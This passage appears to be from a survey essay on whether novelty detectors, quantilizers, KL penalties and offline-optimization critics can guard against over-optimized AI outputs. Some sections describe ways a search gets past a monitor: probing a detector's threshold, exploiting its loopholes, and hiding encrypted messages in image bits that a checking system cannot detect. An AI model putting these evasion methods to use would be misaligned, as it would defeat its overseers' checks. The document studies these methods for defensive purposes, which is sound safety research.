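Unfamiliar style can make an expert suspicious of a correct proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that another of OpenAI's proofs explains routine material at length and then introduces its central idea without comment. When a paper is written this way, Yuen would normally suspect that its author was hiding something. The Lean version showed that the proof was correct but didn't help Yuen understand why.

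Machine checking can also accept the wrong thing, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would pass. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Can a concept generalize as intended?

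In the 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky about burritos, Christiano preferred to use a judge that people can run rather than hope that an AI will extend a concept as they intend. Lean is such a judge for proofs. An unfamiliarity check relies on that hope, because its measure of distance has to extend from known burritos to new ones the way people would want.

Christiano nevertheless called Yudkowsky's optimism about such generalization defensible, and conceded that a good enough judge would require progress on several big research problems. Handing the judge a finished burrito would probably not be enough. Christiano said the biggest open problem for the approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge succeed.

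The experiments by Li and colleagues are evidence against assuming that a learned measure of distance will work as intended on new kinds of input, because their network had learned everything it needed to recognize cats but still failed to flag a dog as unfamiliar.

### Base rates and the cost of review

Even a detector that catches most bad outputs will raise mostly false alarms if bad outputs are rare. Suppose an optimizer produces 10,000 outputs, 10 of them bad, and the detector catches 90% of the bad ones. The results depend on how many of the 9,990 good outputs it also flags:

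| | 5% of good outputs flagged | 60% of good outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Good outputs flagged | About 500 | 5,994 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Bad outputs expected in a random sample of the same size | 0.5 | 6 |

The 5% column fits a routine task, such as making ordinary burritos. The 60% column might fit a search for new drugs or proofs, where most good outputs look novel. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 18 (90% divided by 5%) in the routine case but by only 1.5 in the novel one. The odds start at 1 to 999, so they stay low in both cases. For half of the flagged outputs to be bad, the detector could flag only about 0.09% of good outputs.

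A defender of the check can reply that flagged outputs could go to a person for review instead of being rejected, as in Yudkowsky's proposal that a system should flag an unusual step and wait for approval. This reply is strong for the routine task, where reviewers examine about 509 outputs instead of 10,000 and see nine of the ten bad ones. The risk that an unreviewed output is bad falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

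The reply is much weaker for the novel task. Reviewers would have to examine 6,003 outputs, and the detector would find only three more of the ten bad ones than the six they would find by picking that many outputs at random. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 3,000 hours, compared with about 250 for the routine task. A higher threshold would reduce the work, but if bad outputs look no stranger than good novel ones, it would miss the same proportion of bad outputs as it removed of false alarms.

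Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of the good outputs they see, the routine task loses about 10 good outputs and the novel task about 120, while stopping at most nine bad ones. Those 120 could include the new drug or the unexpected proof that was the reason for running the search.

The detector's value also depends on how much work a reliable judgment takes. If a program can check every proof quickly, there is no reason to check only the strange ones, and checking them all would also cover the bad output that the detector missed. If each judgment takes a month of laboratory work, choosing what to test matters a great deal, but a laboratory testing one output at a time would still need about 500 years to test all 6,003 flagged outputs.

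## The objection that a strong optimizer will find what the detector misses

A detector that measures the right thing and rarely errs can still fail on the output that a search returns. Its error rate is an average, and a search for the highest score may lead to the outputs that the detector misjudges.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a program's designs is bad but would pass the detector. An operator generates 1,000 designs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the undetected bad designs score no differently from the rest, the chance of keeping one is still 0.1%. If they outscore everything else, the operator keeps one whenever the batch contains any, which happens about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The detector's average error is the same in both cases. The second case is the worst possible, but a flaw that saved money and affected nothing the detector measures could come close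 to it. Choosing the best of 1,000 can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 1,000, which is about ten bits of unnaturalness in Taylor's measure.

### Many candidates, few misses

Discarding flagged designs and trying again also gives rare misses more chances. If each bad candidate has a 0.1% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − 0.999ᴺ:

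| Bad candidates tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the chance below 1% with 10,000 bad candidates, the detector could pass only about one in a million.

The results are not independent if the candidates share a flaw. Suppose 100 burritos contain the same poison, which the detector either catches in all of them or misses in all of them. The chance that any of them passes is then 0.1% instead of 9.5%. For 100 candidates chosen in advance, no form of dependence can raise the chance above 10%, the sum of the individual chances. For 10,000 candidates that sum is 1,000%, so it sets no useful limit.

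These limits hold only if every candidate has the same 0.1% chance of passing, which may not be true once the search learns from rejections. After the detector rejects several poisons from one chemical family, the search can try another family, where the chance of passing may be much higher. Assuming independence overstates the risk from many copies of one idea but can understate the risk from a search that adapts.

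### Loopholes and near neighbors

Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own proposal, warning that a strong search might find something dangerous inside a conservative concept. If a system's safety depends on the concept, the concept must have no loopholes. He suggests that the central idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have none, but he is not sure.

After a rejection, an optimizer may turn to what is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if a system's best option is X and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best option may be the one most like X that escapes the penalty. A later post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, adds that the banned behavior probably scored highly, and similar behaviors may score highly for the same reasons.

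A strong optimizer is likely to find what the detector misses under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that blocking one option sends it to another. Second, there must be too many options for anyone to check them all. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the center square works because no other square is strategically almost the same, but a ban on giving people heroin leaves many other drugs available. Third, the system's criterion must differ from what people want. A good chess program doesn't need a series of patches, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

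The Arbital page uses this argument to support approved categories over lists of banned ones, which will have gaps, like the list of poisons in the burrito problem. An unfamiliarity check is closer to an approved category, and the accepted option nearest to a rejected one may be harmless. If a detector rejects screwdrivers shorter than 5 cm, the search may settle on one exactly 5 cm long that works well. The danger is that the search then saves money on something the detector does not measure, such as the hardness of the steel.

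### What information the search has

The objection is strongest when training rewards a system for passing the detector. Training changes the system, so the first design it proposes afterwards may already pass. The system may have made millions of attempts during training, so a low rejection rate afterwards is no longer reassuring. Taylor and colleagues describe training one system to write answers that a second system cannot tell from human ones. If the second understands grammar but not content, the first learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. According to MIRI's talk, a system more capable than its judge could also make very unhuman changes too subtle for the judge to notice.

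A search that has a copy of the detector but was not trained against it still has to find a design that passes. It can test as many candidates on its copy as its computing power allows, and the operator never sees the rejections. If the detector's unfamiliarity score varies smoothly with the design, the search can also calculate which small change would lower the score fastest.

A search that receives only verdicts can get information only by submitting designs, but a few well-chosen ones can be enough. Suppose the detector accepts a 20 cm screwdriver and rejects a microscopic one. By repeatedly testing the midpoint between the shortest accepted length and the longest rejected one, the search can locate the limit to within 0.2 micrometers in 20 tests. Finding a loophole that involves hundreds of measurements at once would usually take far more tests. The operator can limit the number of tests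 and investigate a run of rejections, so the objection is weaker when the search receives only verdicts.

The search cannot favor designs that the detector misses if it has no information about the detector and the operator doesn't keep asking for replacements. A bad design then gets through only if whatever raises its proxy score happens to leave it looking ordinary. The selection argument alone cannot establish how common this is.

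Secrecy is a weak basis for a safeguard, though. Taylor and colleagues consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system's ignorance of something it could discover. Crude guesses can also get past a filter. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of spammers who got explicit images past filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large colored rectangle over part of the picture. The study suggested that the spammers relied on a stock of tricks rather than working out changes from how the filter operated.

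A more capable detector does not always help either. In another example from Taylor and colleagues, a system draws pictures of cats and hides messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the pixels, which would normally be random. It encrypts the messages with the recipient's public key. A second system checking the pictures without the private key has no effective way to tell these bits from random ones, even if it is more intelligent than the first.

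### Functions that are learnable but not optimizable from samples

Learning a function well on average can be useless for finding its best point. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves this for an algorithm that must choose an option when it knows the true values of only a random sample of options.

Their main theorem concerns *coverage functions*. Suppose a phone company can build towers at k of n possible sites, and the value of a choice is the number of people within reach of at least one tower. A learner needs only a moderate number of samples to predict the value of almost any choice drawn from the same distribution, to within whatever percentage the company wants. If the company can look up the value of any choice, optimizing is also easy. Adding the most helpful site at each step always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%,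 of the best possible value. Yet both advantages together are not enough:

*For polynomial-sized coverage functions, no algorithm that uses polynomially many samples, from any distribution, can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−Ω(√log n)) of the best value.*

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n, and "polynomial-sized" applies this limit to the number of people or places to cover. The Ω means that the exponent's size is at least some constant times √log n when n is large, so the fraction shrinks towards zero and no fixed percentage is achievable for all n. Unlimited computing time would not help, because the samples don't contain the necessary information.

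The proof divides the sites into groups of k, plus some extra sites. The towers in one group, the good one, mostly reach different people, while those in each of the other groups mostly reach the same people. Balkanski and colleagues construct the function so that a handful of sites has the same value whether it comes from the good group or a bad one. A small random choice contains only a handful from each group, so the learner cannot tell from its value which group is good. A large random choice contains so many extra sites that they reach everyone. The learner can therefore predict almost every value correctly without identifying the good group, but the best choice is that entire group. With 100 groups, an algorithm that guesses will be right one time in 100.

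The same gap exists for minimization. *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) constructs functions with values from 0 to 1 that are learnable and easy to minimize when an algorithm can look up values. With only polynomially many samples, no algorithm can guarantee a result much closer to the minimum than 1/2, which a trivial algorithm already achieves. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (2017), by the same researchers, shows that the number of samples needed for a useful result can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for convex (bowl-shaped) functions, whose minimum is usually easy to find.

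These theorems describe the worst case and don't apply to every function. If the value of a set is the value of its best element, an algorithm can find that element from samples even when it cannot learn the values of the others. Balkanski and colleagues use this case to show that a learned function does not have to be accurate everywhere.

### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, ask where a learned function does have to be accurate. They answer that accuracy along the optimizer's path can be enough. If f is the true function and g the learned one, their condition is that, with high probability,

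(1 − β) f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ (1 + β) f(x)

for every x that the algorithm evaluates while it optimizes g. Here β is the largest relative error allowed.

An optimizer's path can cover a tiny part of the search space. An algorithm that chooses 10 of 1,000 tower sites by adding the best one at each step evaluates 9,955 sets out of more than 10²³ possible sets of ten. Qian and colleagues prove that this algorithm achieves a guaranteed share of the best value if the condition holds. For coverage functions, their formula guarantees 65% for ten sites with perfect accuracy and 59% with errors of up to 1%. Errors accumulate over longer paths, so for 100 sites the same 1% error lowers the guarantee from 63% to 31%. They prove similar results for a local search and, when the learned slopes are accurate, for convex minimization.

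This reply does not contradict the earlier theorems. If a learner could meet the condition with small enough errors on the 2015 coverage functions, the algorithm would achieve a fixed share of the best value, which those theorems rule out. Samples from those functions therefore cannot provide the accuracy that the path requires. Whether samples can do so in a practical problem is an empirical question. Qian and colleagues also built a method that learns from plausible sequences of improving designs. Its average rank was 3.1 among 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection of design problems. That supports concentrating on likely paths, although a good rank does not show that the learned model was accurate at every step.

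All of these results concern learned objectives, which an algorithm tries to maximize or minimize. They do not prove that a learned detector must have a loophole. A detector does not have to find the best design and may reject anything doubtful. In the impossibility proofs, the algorithm fails by returning a poor option, not by getting a bad one past a check.

The distinction between average accuracy and accuracy at selected points also applies to the detector, which can be right about almost every design and wrong about the ones the search submits. The more hopeful reply, that the detector only has to be right about those designs, applies too. If the detector plays no part in the search, the operator can run the optimizer, have people label designs from along its path, and train the detector on them. But if passing the detector is part of the objective, retraining it changes the objective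 and may lead the search to designs unlike any that people have labeled.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Some learning algorithms have guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework for such algorithms, called KWIK. The learner receives inputs one at a time. For each input, it either gives an answer, which must be accurate to within a set margin, or outputs "I don't know" and then observes the outcome. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must also be bounded.

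The simplest such learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the observations so far and answers only when all the rules agree. Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar that has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner eliminates at least one pair each time it says "I don't know", so it says this at most 379 times, even though more than a million different groups could turn up.

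The framework allows any inputs, including ones that depend on the learner's behavior, so an optimizer's outputs meet its condition on inputs. The harder condition to meet is *realizability*, which requires the correct rule to be among those the learner considers. If none of the rules account for a certain poison, they may all classify a burrito containing it as safe. MIRI's talk calls this one of the main problems with KWIK, since the real world is too complicated for any system's hypotheses to include an exact description of it. Taylor and colleagues mention a version that relaxes realizability, but it may need exponentially many labels even for linear rules.

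The number of questions can also be very large. Suppose an item is acceptable only if it meets every requirement on an unknown list, drawn from 40 yes-or-no features. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of a million times (2²⁰). A learner that may make mistakes, and rejects any item it cannot confirm, makes at most 41. It starts by requiring every feature of the first acceptable item, then drops any requirement that a later acceptable item fails to meet. The true requirements always stay on its list, so it never accepts a bad item, and every mistake is a false alarm.

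This is a good result for a conservative detector, but it requires the true rule to be such a list of recorded features. Someone also has to find the 41 good items among everything the learner rejects, and a search could submit any number of bad ones. KWIK's total is so much higher because it counts each request for a label.

### Guarantees for arbitrary test items

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid asking for labels by looking at a whole batch of test items. Their algorithm trains a classifier on labeled examples, then searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all those examples but disagrees on many test items. It rejects the items where they disagree, and repeats this until no such rule disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch. The true rule also fits the labeled examples, so by then it can disagree with the classifier on at most that share.

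The simplest case resembles a detector trained only on good examples. Suppose screwdrivers are bad if their length falls within one unknown range, and no human-made example falls in that range. The bad range then lies within a single gap between human-made lengths. If an operator rejects all the new designs in any gap that contains more than five of them, at most five bad designs will get through. To guarantee that none get through, the operator would have to reject every new design whose length did not exactly match a human-made one.

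In general, with n training examples and n test items, the algorithm can guarantee with probability 1 − δ that both the share of accepted errors in the batch and the share of ordinary items rejected are at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

The number d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of items that the family's rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. With d = 10, a million examples, a million test items and δ = 1%, ε is about 2%, so as many as 20,500 bad designs could pass.

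The adversary may know everything about the classifier and the algorithm, so a search with full access to the detector meets the guarantee's conditions on test items. The guarantee also covers new batches that the search submits after earlier rejections. However, it requires the true rule to belong to a family of limited flexibility and to depend only on recorded features, which remains doubtful. If even the best rule in the family is wrong about 1% of items, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and unnecessary rejections stay below about 3.5%.

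The batch is essential because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it with tiny variations, and each copy looks normal on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues did this with images of handwritten letters, and an existing method that judged each item separately got all the copies wrong. But an optimizer that submits a single carefully chosen design produces no suspicious cluster to detect.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, improve the guarantee by giving each abstention a fixed cost α, where an error costs 1. Their algorithm chooses when to abstain so as to minimize the worst total cost under any rule that fits the training data. The expected cost per item is at most

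α × TV + (2d log₂ 3n)/n,

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 if the training and test distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With d = 10 and a million items of each kind, the second term is about 0.0004. For ordinary items, the total cost is then at most that of about 430 errors in a million, compared with 20,500 under the earlier limit.

The conditions are much the same, so an optimizer's output again qualifies if the true rule belongs to the family. But a strong optimizer's designs may hardly overlap with human ones, which makes TV close to 1. If a human review costs 1% as much as an undetected error, the limit is about 0.0104 times the cost of an error per design, slightly more than the cost of reviewing everything. The limit applies only to the combined cost of reviews and errors, so with no reviews it would allow about 10,400 undetected errors in a million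 designs. An operator who builds only the highest-scoring accepted design could still build one of those errors.

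## The case for limiting the search instead of inspecting its result

A detector inspects a design only after the search has picked out an extreme one. Some researchers would rather use closeness to human examples earlier, to limit how the system generates outputs.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* of outputs that people, or a trusted system, would ordinarily produce. It ranks these outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer. Giving patients another fatal illness would reduce cancer rates, but people would hardly ever propose it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores very well.

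Each output in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output has probability zero. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of an ordinary output, a limit similar to the one given by Taylor's bits of unnaturalness. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, or about 6.6 bits.

Suppose one human plan in 100,000 is disastrous, and the disastrous plans have the highest proxy scores. A system that searched every possible plan for the highest score would certainly pick one. A system that drew 10,000 human-like plans and took the highest-scoring one would pick a disastrous plan about 9.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random among the top 100 of those 10,000, so its risk would be 0.1%. The 0.1% figure holds even if nobody can recognize a disastrous plan by looking at it.

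The random choice is essential. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) considers a system that subtracts a penalty for improbable actions from its score and then takes the best action. This system still tends to settle on one action, and if people would take that action one time in a million, the expected harm could be a million times the ordinary level. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

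Carey also explains how the choice of q depends on the hidden harm of ordinary behavior. If that harm averages at most k, the guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q. Suppose the scores of human plans are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and k is 0.1. Copying people guarantees 9.9. Choosing from the top 10% raises the average score to 13.5 and guarantees 12.5. Choosing from the top 1% raises the average score to 15.3 but guarantees only 5.3, because the hidden harm could average as much as 10.

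### When good answers are rare

A quantilizer can multiply the chance of any outcome, good or bad, by at most 1/q. If one human-like proposal in a trillion is a working drug, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds one at most once in ten billion attempts. If its base distribution came from the network that gave AlphaGo's 37th move a one in 10,000 chance, the same quantilizer would have played that move at most 1% of the time.

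Lowering q helps only if good answers are much more common than disasters. To succeed reliably, an operator has to set q at roughly the share of good answers in the base distribution. If one proposal in 1,000 is good and one in a million is disastrous, this setting limits the risk of disaster to about one in 1,000. If the two are equally rare, the bound gives no protection. Carey therefore recommends quantilizers only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

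The base distribution is hard to obtain. A very good model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. *Quantilization*, a reference page, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Unnaturalness also adds up over the steps of a plan. Quantilizing each of two steps separately with q = 0.125 can multiply the expected harm by 64, while quantilizing once over whole two-step plans with the same q multiplies it by at most 8. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the hidden harms of the steps add up. That assumption fails when the harm comes from the combination of steps, as it would if a trading program's ordinary purchases and sales spelled out malicious code that another computer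 then ran.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers already use a related limit when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* trained on people's judgments scores the language model's answers. Training then maximizes

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

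Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the language model before this training, π is the model being trained, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from π₀.

A KL penalty is much weaker than a quantilizer against rare disasters, because KL divergence is an average, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest increase in any output's probability. Suppose the original model would give a certain answer once in 10³⁰ attempts, and the trained model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The answer has become 10²⁸ times as likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.9 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 6.6 bits but cannot make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

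In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens to the true score as a language model moves away from its starting point. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones trained on its labels served as proxy objectives. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true score:

choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

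The constants α and β come from the experiments and differ between the two formulas. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score for the best of n answers would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers. At d = 4 it would be back where it started, even though the proxy score would still be rising. In these experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance. It mostly had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on the training settings.

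Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful. The open reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more a warning about other objectives than a description of those models. Instead of KL divergence, Miao and colleagues penalize distance in a reward model's internal features.

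### A learned model of trusted behavior

Even a limit that works perfectly keeps the system close only to its base distribution, which is usually a learned imitation of trusted people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an advanced system could exploit the difference between the imitation and the people.

The argument concerns a Bayesian imitator, which considers many hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. In a new situation, the evidence cannot rule out the hypothesis that the person would do some simple but terrible thing. If that hypothesis has weight w, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A policy that always acts on the hypothesis therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w). With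 w = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits for the whole sequence, even if it lasts a million steps. If the real person would never act that way, the policy's divergence from the person's own behavior would be infinite.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher, and an unmodified copy played its student. The teacher received reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and a KL penalty kept the teacher close to the original model. The teacher learned to give mostly empty replies. Such replies are unusual for a teacher, but a language model soon comes to expect a repeated pattern, so continuing it adds little to the penalty. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show the full danger, which Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to exhibit.

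They propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If these probabilities add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. The cautious imitator resembles a learner that can answer "I don't know", and both require the truth to be among their hypotheses. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* instead proposes letting the system optimize harder as more becomes known about the quality of the proxy objective.

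### Designing from fixed data

Engineers have tested limits on search most thoroughly in *offline model-based optimization*, where a program must propose a better molecule, protein or robot using only a fixed set of past results. As in the protein searches described earlier, the program looks for designs that a surrogate model rates highly and tends to find ones that the surrogate overrates. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this objective hacking in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They explain that a program with fixed data has reason to avoid uncertain designs, which a program able to run new experiments would seek out to learn from.

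Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, limit the search with a *source critic*. This is a neural network that learns to give high scores to designs in the dataset and low scores to designs from the optimizer, so it acts as a detector. In the version that performed best, the method works as follows:

1. For molecules and sequences, one network translates each design into a list of numbers, and a surrogate model predicts its quality from the list.
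2. The program generates 64 designs and trains the critic to tell them from the dataset. A limit on the critic's weights keeps its scores from changing too abruptly between similar designs.
3. It scores each design z by f(z) − λ(c̄ − c(z)), where f is the predicted quality, c is the critic's score and c̄ is the average critic score in the dataset.
4. It chooses λ by comparing 200 settings, then uses the penalized scores to propose the next 64 designs.
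5. It retrains the critic every four rounds. After 32 rounds, it returns the designs with the highest penalized scores.

Suppose one design has a predicted quality of 10 but a critic score 2 below average, and another has a predicted quality of 7 and an average critic score. The unfamiliar design wins by 8 to 7 when λ = 1 but loses by 2 to 7 when λ = 4. A high enough prediction can therefore outweigh the penalty, even though the method is meant to accept only designs that look at least as familiar as the average one in the dataset.

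In one task, the program had to design a water-repelling molecule and lost points for rings. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the dataset had two or more carbon rings, and the surrogate's typical error was 25.5 on those molecules and 4.6 overall. Without the critic, the search chose a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. With the critic, it chose a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, about twice the best score in the dataset.

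These are average true scores for the same search method with and without the critic. The first task is the water-repelling molecule, and the others come from Design-Bench:

| Task | Best in dataset | One design: without critic | One design: with critic | Best of 128: without critic | Best of 128: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-repelling molecule | 11.3 | −52.5 | 21.3 | 135.3 | 122.1 |
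| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.60 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| DNA for gene expression | 7.12 | 5.65 | 7.51 | 8.26 | 8.36 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The critic helped most when the program could test only one design. That design beat the best one in the dataset on six of the study's eight tasks with the critic and on three without it. When the program could test 128 designs and keep the best, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the critic slightly lowered the result for the molecule. An operator who can test many designs can tolerate some bad ones, and a few of the unfamiliar ones turn out to be excellent.

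*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) adds a KL term that pulls the whole set of proposals towards the variety in the dataset, with more weight on its better designs. With gradient ascent on the surrogate, the best of 128 designs exceeded the dataset's score by 14.2 points on average, compared with 10.5 for the earlier critic method and 6.8 for no limit. The designs were also far more varied. However, the median design was less competitive than with other methods, which matters to anyone who builds a design without testing it first.

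*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) was less favorable to the critic. It compared 22 methods, including its own, on four Design-Bench tasks. The critic method's average rank was 15.25, worse than plain gradient ascent's 12.75. For a simulated ant robot, its best design scored 0.224, well below the 0.565 already in the dataset. The critic method scored almost the same in both studies on the two tasks they shared, so its lower rank reflects the other tasks and stronger results for other methods. Dao and colleagues had an interest in their own method, which ranked first, but their results show that a source critic does not reliably improve designs.

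### Changing how the score is learned

Another approach is to give the search a better surrogate, so that it has fewer errors to exploit. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) argues that the surrogate only has to put designs in the right order. If three designs have true scores of 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 100, 200 and 900 are badly wrong but still rank the best design first, while predictions of 1, 2.1 and 2 are much closer but rank the second-best design first.

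They checked this on high-scoring designs that the surrogates had not seen. For short DNA sequences, surrogates with smaller prediction errors did not lead to better final designs (rank correlation −0.24), but surrogates that ordered designs well did (0.52). The correlation for ordering was weaker on three of the other four tasks, between −0.09 and 0.26.

Their method trains a surrogate to rank lists of 1,000 designs. Its best version had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 methods, and the best rival had 5.9. For the ant robot, it scored 0.949, compared with 0.273 for gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the ordinary method's training loss, the ant's score rose to just 0.280. Most of the full method's gain must have come from its other parts, such as how it builds the lists and scales the surrogate's output.

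Learning to rank does not rule out any designs, so it does not reject good ones that look strange. It also does not protect against a strange design that the surrogate wrongly ranks first. The theoretical guarantee that Tan and colleagues cite covers new lists drawn from the same distribution as the training lists, but a strong optimizer moves outside that distribution.

### A novelty detector inside a planner

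MOReL, a method for learning to act from recorded experience, applies a novelty detector to plans (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, *MOReL: Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). It trains several models to predict what happens when a system takes a given action in a given state. It treats a state-action pair as unfamiliar if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the planner's simulation, any unfamiliar pair leads to a state called HALT, which ends the plan with a large penalty.

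Suppose an ordinary plan earns 1 point on each of 100 steps, while a shortcut appears to earn 500 points but has an unfamiliar second step. The planner stops scoring a plan at its first unfamiliar step and subtracts 50 points. If the shortcut's first step earns 1 point, its total is −49, so the planner chooses the ordinary plan. A check on the finished plan might also reject the shortcut, but it would leave the operator without a plan.

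Kidambi and colleagues prove that a plan's value in this pessimistic simulation is approximately a lower limit on its real value if the detector flags every state-action pair that the learned model predicts badly. In practice, the detector can miss some of these pairs, because several models trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The method also checks only one state and action at a time, so it could flag a plan that hires contractors a million times only if the state recorded how many the system had already hired.

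MOReL protects against errors in predicting what will happen, but it assumes the rewards are right. A plan made of familiar, well-predicted steps can still be over-optimized if the proxy objective leaves out something people care about.

### Compared with a final check

Moving a detector into the search may change less than it seems. Suppose a system can rank every possible design by proxy score. If it searches only among designs that the detector accepts, it returns the highest-scoring one. If it searches all designs and moves down the ranking until the detector accepts one, it returns the same design. Limiting the search saves time and helps when retrying takes a lot of resources, but both methods can exploit any loophole in the detector.

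A final check has an advantage over limiting the search if the operator stops to investigate after a rejection, because the rejected design is a sign that the proxy objective favors something strange. A system that never considers such designs doesn't give this warning. The operator can also check designs from a system someone else built, whereas limiting the search requires control over how the system works.

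The guarantee that quantilizers provide also covers harms that leave an output looking ordinary, which neither arrangement of a detector can do. In exchange, quantilizers rarely find an answer that people would almost never have proposed. Source critics and MOReL can go further from ordinary behavior, but they search against their own detector, so its low unfamiliarity score is not independent evidence that the result is safe.

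An operator can limit the search and also inspect its result with a second detector that is kept out of the search. In the example of the disastrous plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 limited the risk to one in 1,000. If the second detector caught 90% of the disastrous plans that the quantilizer selected, about one in 10,000 plans would be disastrous and get through. The detector would have to catch 90% of disastrous plans with high proxy scores, since those are the ones a quantilizer selects.

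## Do over-optimized outputs stand out when the detector is not part of the search?

Results vary widely on how often over-optimized outputs look unusual when nothing pushes them to look ordinary. Experiments on language models, simulated policies, coding agents, molecules and text have found everything from clear separation to results worse than chance.

### Language-model answers in a compressed space

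Miao, Ding and colleagues ran the broadest test on language models, reported in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations, then used reinforcement learning to raise the models' scores from a reward model. They compared the models' answers to prompts from 15 datasets before and after reinforcement learning.

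Their own reward model has a narrow middle stage called an *information bottleneck*. An encoder summarizes each answer as 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise added, and a decoder has to compute the score from this summary alone. The training data are pairs of answers in which people preferred x₁ to x₂, and training maximizes

log σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)) − β [KL(p(s|x₁)‖N) + KL(p(s|x₂)‖N)].

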